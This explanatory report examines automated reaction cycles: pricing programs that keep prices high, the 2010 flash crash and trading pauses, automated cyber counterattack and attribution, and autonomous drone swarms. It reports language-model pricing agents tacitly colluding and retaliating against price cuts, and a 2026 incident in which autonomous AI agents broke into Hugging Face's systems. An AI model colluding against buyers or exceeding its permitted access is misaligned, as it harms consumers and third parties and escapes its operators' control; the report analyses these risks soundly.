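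The models' pricing also looked like reward and punishment. After a competitor set a low price, a model tended to keep its own prices low for several periods, and the effect faded over time. The instructions that led to higher prices also produced stronger reactions. Fish and colleagues conclude that the models avoid price cuts partly because they expect retaliation, and that they sometimes retaliate when a competitor cuts its price. The claim about expecting retaliation has better support than the corresponding claim about Q-learning, because the researchers changed the models' reasoning and saw prices change as a result. The claim that the models retaliate rests on patterns in the prices. Such patterns have misled people about Q-learning programs, which reacted to a helpful price rise in the same way as to a cut.

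Other work has found language models limiting competition in different ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided up several product markets without communicating, each concentrating on some of the products. It also describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which harm arises because a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of the AI agents that shop for customers, and the two strategies reinforce each other.

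### What buyers lose

Buyers lose when the programs settle on a stable price above the competitive level. At a price of 1.78 in Calvano and colleagues' market, customers pay 21 per cent more than under competition and buy 12 per cent less. By the market's demand formula, they lose about $1.37 for every extra dollar the two sellers earn, because some customers who would have bought at the competitive price don't buy.

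The main obstacles to intervention here are incentives, information and law, rather than slow human reactions. A seller's staff could change the program at any time, but it is making them money, and a steady price doesn't look like an emergency. Buyers have a reason to intervene but can't see the programs. A competition authority could step in, but the law mostly targets explicit agreements, which these programs don't make. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, warn that collusion can happen without the sellers knowing, and call for a change in policy.

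*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever rule or learning method produced them. The choice of remedy still depends on the cause. An authority can obtain a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which it cannot do with a human manager. But if it only forces a price cut and watches the rival respond, it may mistake a tendency to return to the old price for punishment for the cut.

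If high prices depend on which two programs are paired, separating the pair should lower them. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and matched trained programs with ones they had not trained against, the average price's excess over the competitive level fell by 80 per cent. In the 2020 experiment, re-matched programs could keep learning, and their profits recovered much of the loss within tens of thousands of periods. An authority that relied on re-matching would therefore have to keep doing it.

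## The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent for the day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent, then recovered almost as fast. People had about four and a half minutes to act. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

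The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000, and all trading in it took place electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

### A sale tied to volume

News of the Greek debt crisis had unsettled the markets all day. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators didn't name the company, but *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces their summary, quotes a New York Times article identifying it as Waddell & Reed Financial.

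The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the number traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier large sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and hold little at any moment, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of the total. The company's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers may not yet have absorbed its earlier sales. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

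Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. They were passing the same contracts around, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. By then the standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

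At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

### How the selling fed on itself

Tying the pace of an order to trading volume is normally reasonable, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but it works badly when traders are reselling the same contracts to each other. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, explains how this hot-potato volume could speed up an order set to 9 per cent of trading volume.

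Suppose each contract that the company sells changes hands n times within a minute, including the first sale. The program responds by selling another 0.09n contracts, so the loop gain is 0.09n. If each contract changes hands twice, the gain is 0.18 and the extra selling quickly dies out. The gain exceeds 1 only if

n > 1 / 0.09, or about 11

During the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. So n may have briefly exceeded 11, but these totals don't show how much of the trading involved the company's contracts.

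This feedback was also fairly slow. The program based its selling on the previous minute of trading, so it had time for only four or five rounds between 2:41 and the pause. The feedback alone can't explain a drop of 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. The high-frequency traders reacted to each other much faster. When one reached the limit of what it was willing to hold, it sold to another, which soon had to sell too. With so few other buyers left, each sale could push the price down further.

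The company's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising rapidly. Following the same rule, it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery, when buyers had returned, as it had during the crash, when there were few.

The crash was a reaction cycle between the company's program and the high-frequency traders' programs, but neither side was retaliating. The company's program responded to volume, while the traders' programs responded to prices and to their own holdings. The CME doesn't reveal who is behind an order, so no program could have identified an opponent to retaliate against.

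### When every buyer has its own off switch

The pause stopped the fall in the E-mini, but many individual shares kept falling. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between related markets, had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the equivalent shares. Their trades had spread the fall to the stock market, where SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, lost more than 6 per cent.

Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. At about 2:45 many of these programs stopped. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real or the result of bad data, how much the firm could lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a disaster they hadn't yet heard about. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because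 volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders could be filled only at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that market makers post far from the real price because they are required to quote one. A few shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000.

More than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, once people had checked their data and started buying again.

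### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed every regular E-mini trade made during the main trading hours from 3 to 6 May, using data that identified the buying and selling accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up about 34 per cent of trading volume on the three days before the crash. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

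While the price was falling, the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices much as they had on the previous three days, but other, less active intermediaries changed their behaviour. The less active intermediaries kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause in trading. The high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts before the pause, roughly twice as many as buyers were still offering to take when trading stopped.

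High-frequency traders also tended to trade just before prices moved. On the days before the crash, they made about 34 per cent of the purchases that immediately accepted an existing offer to sell. Their share rose to 58 per cent for the last 100 contracts before a price rise and fell to 15 per cent for the first 100 at the new price. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

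Their behaviour could still have done harm, even though the study found that it hardly changed. A reaction rule can work well for three days and make a crash worse on the fourth because the rest of the market has changed. The study also can't separate cause from effect, since prices and holdings influence each other. It isn't independent of the official account either, because the regulators drew on an early version of it and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

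### The disputes over the sell order and spoofing

Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the mutual fund company's program only made offers and waited for buyers. If so, the program would be harder to blame for pushing the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, which would have left the E-mini with fewer buyers. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that "there was no one culprit".

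As Mother Jones (2010) noted, the 2010 report did not attribute the crash to market manipulation. Five years later, however, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had placed large orders to sell E-minis above the current price, making it look as though many people wanted to sell. Programs that respond to standing orders could then lower their own prices, and he could profit from the fall.

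He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash. His orders may have discouraged buyers during the hours when the market was thinning out. But according to the authorities' timeline, he switched off his main spoofing program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. The hot-potato trading and the rush out of shares happened without it, so at most he probably helped create the conditions for the crash.

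### Price spikes that last less than a second

The 2010 crash was slow enough for people to watch. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for much shorter events in stock prices recorded to the millisecond. They counted a crash if the price fell at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, and used equivalent criteria for upward spikes. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between 2006 and early 2011. These became much more common at the shortest durations, which the researchers interpreted as a transition to a market in which only machines react to each other.

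Johnson attributes the events to crowding in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release. He argues that programs that must act this quickly are more likely to behave alike, so they form a "cyber mob" that hits one part of the market together.

A price record can't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't show who traded. In 2012, Golub, Keane and Poon offered a simpler explanation for many events of this kind. US rules let a trader send an intermarket sweep order, which takes the available offers on several exchanges at once without waiting for a better price elsewhere. One large order of this type can cause ten price changes in a fraction of a second without any program reacting to another, so it wouldn't be a reaction cycle.

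Using Nasdaq data that identified high-frequency traders, Brogaard and colleagues found that these traders usually absorbed the pressure when the price of a single share moved sharply, but added to it when several shares moved sharply at the same time. This fits the 2010 crash, in which many shares fell together, better than it fits the idea that high-frequency traders often cause small crashes in single shares.

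The spikes are still good evidence that people can't intervene at this speed. Some ended in less time than the students at Santa Cruz typically took to reply to a defection. But they also ended without anyone stopping them, so any feedback behind them must have died out quickly, unlike the selling in the E-mini.

### How pauses and price bands work

In 2010, the CME had a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a per cent, the system stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. The system then held an auction to find a single opening price, as it did at the start of each day, and returned to normal trading.

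A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out why a market is crashing, but it lets buyers place orders without the price changing in the meantime. The auction then matches all of those orders with sellers at once.

The CME now uses a safeguard called Velocity Logic. According to the help page of Topstep, a trading firm, it pauses trading in a contract for about 2 to 10 seconds when the price moves too fast and there are too few standing orders, and cancels the aggressive orders that triggered the pause. High volatility alone doesn't trigger a pause.

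Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the stock exchanges on pauses for individual shares. The exchanges later replaced these with price bands, which move with a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 and the band is 5 per cent wide on each side, nobody can sell them for less than $95. Such a band would have made a sale at one cent impossible. Trading can continue inside the band, but if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes.

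### Removing the reward for being faster

Pauses and bands take effect only after prices have begun to move sharply. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a change to trading rules that would apply all the time. Most exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time in the order they arrive. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $10.00 when news raises its value to $10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy the share. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker loses nine times out of ten, and each loss costs it 5 cents a share. Because of these losses, it has to charge everyone more or offer fewer shares.

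The three economists found that price gaps between the E-mini and SPY typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each gap hardly changed. Faster equipment reduced the time a firm had to act but did not remove the reward for acting first.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes all matching orders at one price. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than the market maker benefits only if the news arrives so late in the interval that the trader can still submit an order but the market maker can't cancel its offer in time. That happens about once in 10,000 intervals. Even then, several buyers may bid against each other and push the price up to $10.05, so none of them profits from the old offer. Because market makers have less reason to fear losing such races,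 they can offer more shares.

Batch auctions limit how fast programs can react to each other, but they don't necessarily reduce the loop gain. With ten auctions a second, there would still have been 140 rounds in the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading, and a program that sells on rising volume would have kept selling. The auctions might have helped by encouraging more standing offers to buy, so that each sale moved the price less. A market using them would still need a way to stop trading in a crash.

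### How pauses have worked since

On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many of these were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. To trade a fund sensibly, arbitrageurs need to know what the shares it holds are worth. They couldn't tell while some of those shares were paused or not yet open, so many stayed away, and some funds were paused repeatedly.

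US exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 per cent leads to another halt, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the index closed 12 per cent down despite the halt. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The halts couldn't have reversed a fall that came largely from news about the pandemic, whereas in 2010 nothing had happened to the companies themselves.

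The CME's short pauses are closer to the one in 2010. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) describes several 10-second pauses when E-mini trading opened one night in December 2018. During the pauses, the exchange accepted limit orders, which set the worst price a trader will take, but rejected market orders, including parts of larger orders that programs were feeding in. The CME said the pauses had let other traders enter and prevented harder moves, but this is its judgement of its own system, and nobody can know how far the price would have fallen without them.

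South Korea has a rule that blocks trading programs but lets people keep trading. On 7 April 2025, when new US tariffs were driving down share prices around the world, its exchange suspended sell orders from programs for five minutes after a steep fall in stock futures. The main index still closed more than 5 per cent down, which suggests that the programs were not the main reason for the fall.

### When an approaching halt makes people sell

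The prospect of a trading halt can also speed up the fall that the halt is meant to stop. Suppose trading will close for the day once an index is down 7 per cent, and it is already down 6.5. An investor who had planned to sell in the afternoon may not get the chance, so she sells now. Others do the same, and their sales push the index to the limit, which it might not have reached if they had all waited.

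China tried such a rule in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 7 January the index reached both limits within half an hour of the market opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Prices might have fallen that day anyway, but *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a model to show why the rule could have made things worse. As the price approaches the limit, it becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the limit than it would be without a halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

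The effect should be much weaker when the halt is short, because an investor loses little by being unable to sell for five seconds. The limit that triggered the 2010 pause was also harder to predict than a fixed daily percentage limit. However, a short pause gives people less time to understand what is happening, so a longer one may be better when the cause is unclear.

### One exchange for every trader

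The five-second pause in E-mini trading worked in 2010 because traders had nowhere else to sell E-minis, so one exchange could stop every participant at once. Shares trade on many exchanges. According to CME Group's account of that day, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, and orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. CME Group had an interest in showing that its own safeguard worked better, but the times of the trades support its explanation. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, and Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had started trading again.

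## Automatic counterattack in computer networks

Attacks between two computer networks, unlike trades, don't pass through an exchange that can pause them, so much depends on what each owner lets its software do. Defensive software can block traffic, isolate an infected machine or patch a flaw, all inside the owner's systems. Software can also attack the machines an intrusion seems to come from.

Blocking can be part of a reaction cycle, because an attacking program may try another route when one is blocked. But blocking can't start a cycle of retaliation, since it does no damage to the other side's machines. Suppose two friendly networks mistake each other's traffic for an attack and both block it. The traffic stops, and neither network has anything to react to. If each had disabled some of the other's machines instead, both would have had a real attack to respond to.

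Automatic blocking can still cause disruption. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that even human defenders often need permission to remove a user or take a service offline. But most of the disruption affects the owner who chose to automate, whereas a mistaken counterattack harms someone else.

### MonsterMind

In an interview published in *Wired* in August 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a program called MonsterMind. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details NSA plans for cyberwarfare tool*, the software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks. Snowden said it could then launch a counterattack without human involvement.

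The press reports all rely on that interview, but they differ on whether the program was already running. The Democrat-Gazette described it as "in the works", and The Moscow Times' *Snowden* (2014) also reported that it was still under development. Common Dreams (2014) wrote about it partly as if it were already running. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that MonsterMind could strike back or that it ever did.

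Snowden objected that attackers often route their attacks through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." If Russia had a similar system and traced the counterattack, its reply would hit the United States, which really had attacked it. Only the first reply would be a mistake, as when a tit-for-tat player misreads a move. The attacker in China would need to act only once, and might do so to set the United States and Russia against each other.

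### Deciding whom to hit

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender that can't be sure which of several potential attackers attacked it. At most one attacker gets an opportunity and chooses whether to attack. The defender then receives a signal, meaning everything it can learn about the incident, such as where the servers are and how the code is written, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

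The signal can mislead the defender in three ways:

- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers working for the party's Michigan branch had been running a test.
- **Detection failure.** For more than a year, while the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
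- **Misidentification.** In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the US sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The defender gains y, a number between 0 and 1, if it hits the guilty party. If it hits an innocent one, it gets y − 1, which is a loss. Let β be the probability that a suspect is guilty. The expected gain from hitting that suspect is

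βy + (1 − β)(y − 1) = y − (1 − β)

The defender therefore retaliates when β is greater than 1 − y. An attacker loses 1 if the defender hits it, so it attacks when the benefit exceeds the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation.

### A fast reply to the wrong party

One of the paper's examples has two potential attackers, here called Red and Blue. The defender's y is one quarter, so it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure before it retaliates. In 90 periods, Red and Blue each get 30 opportunities on average, and in the other 30 nobody can attack. A successful attack is worth 1 to Red on 24 of its opportunities and 0.5 on the rest. For Blue it is worth 1 on half of them and 0.25 on the other half. The risk of retaliation deters only the less valuable attacks, which leaves 24 by Red and 15 by Blue. The defender sees them as follows:

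| | Looks like Red | Looks like Blue | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red's 24 attacks** | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| **Blue's 15 attacks** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that Red is guilty when an attack looks like Red's is

16 / (16 + 5) = 76 per cent

That is just enough to meet the defender's rule, so software following the rule hits Red 21 times. In 5 of those cases, nearly one in four, Red had done nothing.

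Now suppose that the defender can spend a week checking for a clue that Red leaves in 90 per cent of its attacks and Blue in 10 per cent. If the defender waits and retaliates against Red only when it finds the clue, it retaliates about 15 times and is wrong about 3 per cent of the time. When the clue is missing, Blue is the more likely attacker, but the defender is only 74 per cent sure and does not retaliate.

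Red's risk of retaliation per attack falls from 67 to 60 per cent, which still deters the attacks worth only 0.5 to it. Waiting a week therefore prevents nearly all the mistaken replies to Red without weakening deterrence, as long as Red believes the reply will come. Waiting would be no use if the reply were meant to interrupt the attack.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Suppose better detection lets the defender notice the eight attacks by Red that it used to miss, but they look like Blue's. Previously, every detected attack that looked like Blue's came from Blue. If attack rates stayed the same, Blue would be responsible for only 5 of the 13 attacks that now look like its own, so the defender stops responding to attacks of this kind.

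Blue no longer fears retaliation, so it attacks at all 30 opportunities, and 10 of its attacks look like Red's. When an attack looks like Red's, the defender can now be only 62 per cent confident (16 in 26) that Red is guilty, so it stops retaliating against Red as well. Red then also attacks whenever it can. The total rises from 39 attacks to 60, although the defender now detects more of them.

Baliga and colleagues found that a defender can also weaken deterrence by seeking too much certainty about an attack. Suppose the United States retaliates against some attacks from North Korean servers, then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When that code is missing, US officials have more reason to suspect a false alarm and are less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. Reducing false alarms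 always strengthens deterrence in the model, and so does detecting more attacks if identifying them gets no harder.

### Fixing the blame on one suspect

Blue benefits from Red's reputation, because the more the defender suspects Red, the less it suspects Blue. If the defender's software hit Red after every detected attack, Blue could attack without risk. Baliga and colleagues argue that a US policy focused on China and Russia would encourage other attackers, and that these attackers' extra attacks would make China and Russia less suspect. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they add that hitting back hard after every attack risks retaliating against the wrong party.

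In the model, if the defender becomes more willing to retaliate against any suspect it thinks guilty, every attacker attacks less. Attackers become bolder only when the defender concentrates its suspicion on a different attacker.

Attackers also imitate known suspects. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts that attackers will more often imitate countries that attack frequently, and those whose attacks are easy to identify, because evidence pointing to them is more convincing. Software that retaliated automatically on such evidence would make imitation even more useful, because no analyst could question the evidence first.

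### Promising to retaliate

The one advantage of automatic retaliation in this model is that the defender can't change its mind. Suppose that after detection improves, software keeps retaliating against whichever country each attack appears to come from, however unreliable the signal has become. Red and Blue then face the same risks as before, so Red still attacks 24 times and Blue 15. But 13 of the 34 counterattacks hit the wrong party. Of the 13 aimed at Blue, 8 are mistaken. Deterrence survives because the software retaliates when a person would have been right to hesitate.

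Baliga and colleagues show that every attacker attacks less, or at least no more, when the defender can commit to a retaliation policy in advance. The best policy can involve retaliating less after some signals. In one example, it raises the rate of retaliation after the clearest signal from a half to three quarters but lowers it after an ambiguous signal from a half to zero, because an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm once the policy has deterred some real attacks. This supports committing to retaliate when the evidence is strong, but such evidence usually takes time to gather.

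A government can also save time by delegating the decision to a person. In 2018 the United States let the commander of its Cyber Command make many decisions about cyber retaliation with minimal consultation. This shortens the wait for approval but still leaves a person who can question the evidence.

### Whether a mistaken reply starts a cycle

The model ends with the defender's reply, so it can't show whether a cycle would grow. Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution might act as a "firewall" against escalation, because a country that can't tell who attacked it may not retaliate against anyone.

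Suppose each victim blames somebody, rightly or wrongly, 60 per cent of the time, and then replies with an attack of equal strength. An attack draws 0.6 replies on average, so the loop gain is 0.36 and one attack leads to about 1.5 more. Unanswered attacks have the same effect as forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat. The cycle would grow only if each reply were more than 1.67 times as strong as the attack before it. If victims could blame someone 90 per cent of the time, that threshold would fall to 1.11. Faster attribution could therefore make a cycle more likely to grow, even while reducing the number of mistakes.

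Distance limits how fast such a cycle could run. Lohn points out that if attack and defence reach machine speed, the time signals take to travel between distant countries could start to matter. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so two networks that far apart could exchange at most about 200 replies in ten seconds, which is still far too fast for a person to follow.

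### Attacks that outrun analysts

The case for automation is that people can no longer keep up with attacks. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face said such agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster, and that they leave defenders more evidence to interpret. An analyst who spent one minute on each action would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

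The company also defended itself with AI. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces its statement that it had "detected and dissected" the attack largely with its own AI. Language models helped to sort security alerts, and AI agents then analysed the log of the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that the analysis took hours instead of days. Nobody ran the slower investigation for comparison, but the claim is plausible for a log of that size.

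It took longer to find out who was responsible. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI realised the two companies were dealing with the same incident only when it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Any immediate counterattack would have needed a target before either company knew this. The threat of a counterattack couldn't have deterred OpenAI either, because it didn't know that it was attacking Hugging Face. The model of Baliga and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that every attacker chooses to attack.

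AI may make attribution harder or easier. Lohn expects attackers to leave fewer clues as people do less of the work. If Russian and Chinese hackers used the same AI to write a script, for example, investigators could learn little from it about which group was responsible. Attackers could also ask an AI to imitate another group. But AI could help investigators combine evidence about motives, server ownership and leaders' communications. Attribution can now take months or years, and Lohn thinks AI might shorten that.

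The need for speed is a better argument for automating defence than for automating counterattack. Software can block an intrusion by recognising harmful activity, without knowing who is behind it. An immediate counterattack might stop an attack in progress by disabling the machines it comes from, while a delayed one would come too late. But if one of those machines belongs to a hospital, the counterattack may also harm the hospital.

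Hugging Face defended itself but did not counterattack. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company removed the intruders, closed the gaps they had used, rebuilt the affected systems, hired outside experts and went to the police. Both sides used automated systems, but these accounts describe Hugging Face using its own only to detect and analyse the intrusion. Neither this incident nor MonsterMind is a documented case of two networks automatically attacking each other.

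Lohn observes that victims of cyberattacks have mostly shown restraint, responding with cyberattacks of their own and occasionally with arrests or sanctions. Military responses have been rare, although in 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. This record is weak evidence of how automatic systems would respond, because the restraint may have depended on people making the decisions.

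Lohn also warns that AI could lead to a military reply by accident, by increasing the number of attacks. Suppose one attack in 10,000 does enough damage to provoke a military reply. With 1,000 attacks a year, the chance of at least one reply that year is about 10 per cent. With 10,000 attacks, it rises to 63 per cent, even though each attack is no more dangerous.

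## Autonomous weapons facing each other

Governments that held back after a cyberattack had time to decide. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input, so two of them could exchange fire before anyone made a decision. Altmann and Sauer illustrate the danger with two swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their movements among themselves.

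### Two swarms and a glint of sunlight

In their scenario, two governments believe that war may break out, and each has sent a swarm close to the other's. Sunlight glints off something, and one swarm's software classifies the glint as a rocket's flame. A sudden movement by the other swarm or a malfunction could have the same effect. If the rocket were real, a swarm that waited might lose its drones before using them, so the software evades or shoots within a fraction of a second. If it shoots, the other swarm faces a real attack and shoots back, although neither government has decided to start a war.

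In the 2010 crash, one exchange could pause all trading in the E-mini. No authority stands above two armies, so each can halt only its own swarm. The scenario also depends on four assumptions:

- The swarms are close enough to hit each other almost at once.
- Both governments have let software open fire without approval, and have done so during a crisis, before any war has begun.
- A swarm that waits risks heavy losses, so its designers have it shoot at the first sign of attack.
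- Each swarm replies to an attack in kind or more strongly, so the loop gain is at least 1.

Altmann and Sauer add that both sides need such weapons. If only one has them, this kind of escalation doesn't occur.

The last assumption makes a large difference. Suppose each swarm has 100 drones, a reply takes 0.2 seconds, and two drones shoot back for every shot the swarm detects. After one mistaken shot, the replies grow from 2 shots to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The seventh reply, 1.4 seconds after the mistaken shot, would need more drones than the swarm has. Now suppose a swarm shoots back only when it loses a drone, with one shot for each loss, and half of all shots miss. Each shot then draws half a shot in reply on average, so the loop gain across both swarms is one quarter and the whole exchange averages two shots, including the first. The drawback is that a swarm must lose a drone before it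 can shoot back.

Designers could also make false alarms rarer. If each drone gives one false alarm in 10,000 hours of flight, 200 drones in the air will produce one every 50 hours. If the software waits for a second drone in the same swarm to report an attack within a second of the first, random false alarms will coincide only about once in 2,000 years. This check protects poorly against the error in the scenario, because many drones can see the same glint, and drones that run the same software will probably misread it in the same way.

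Once the shooting has started, one side could order its swarm to stop. If the other swarm's software responds only to shots, it will stop too. But Burgess Laird, a researcher at the US institute RAND, warns in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that software programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a lull as a chance to attack harder. A commander who doesn't know which kind of software the enemy has would take a serious risk by stopping first.

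### When flight time sets the pace

The reaction lag in a battle includes the time to decide and the time the weapon takes to arrive. Faster decisions greatly speed up the cycle only if deciding is much of the lag. Suppose two ships 100 kilometres apart fire missiles that travel one kilometre a second, and each crew needs 10 seconds to decide on a reply. Software that decides in 20 milliseconds shortens the 110-second lag by only 9 per cent. If two swarms are 200 metres apart and their bullets arrive in 0.2 seconds, the same software shortens the lag from 10.2 seconds to 0.22, making the cycle 46 times as fast.

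Many small drones attack by flying into the target and exploding. At 30 metres a second, such a drone takes 33 seconds to cover a kilometre, which may give an alert operator enough time to intervene. Opposing systems can therefore exchange attacks in fractions of a second only if they use guns, lasers or jammers, or if the drones are only a few metres apart.

This objection means that a flash war could happen in far fewer situations than the phrase suggests, but it holds only if each side waits for the attack to arrive. The swarm in the scenario reacts to what it takes for a rocket flame, and light from a flame arrives almost instantly. If the two ships fired at the first sign of a launch, both could use up their missiles within seconds. Their crews would then have more than a minute to realise the mistake, but they could not undo it unless they could disarm the missiles in flight. The pressure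 to shoot before losing one's weapons may therefore matter more than the distance between the ships.

### RAND's wargame

RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame, with human players making moves for each country. Yuna Wong, the project's lead author, explained in *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

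In 2020 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported China's decisions. This had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their warships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

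Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then escalated, using AI, drones and submarines to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was among the losses. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.

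China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

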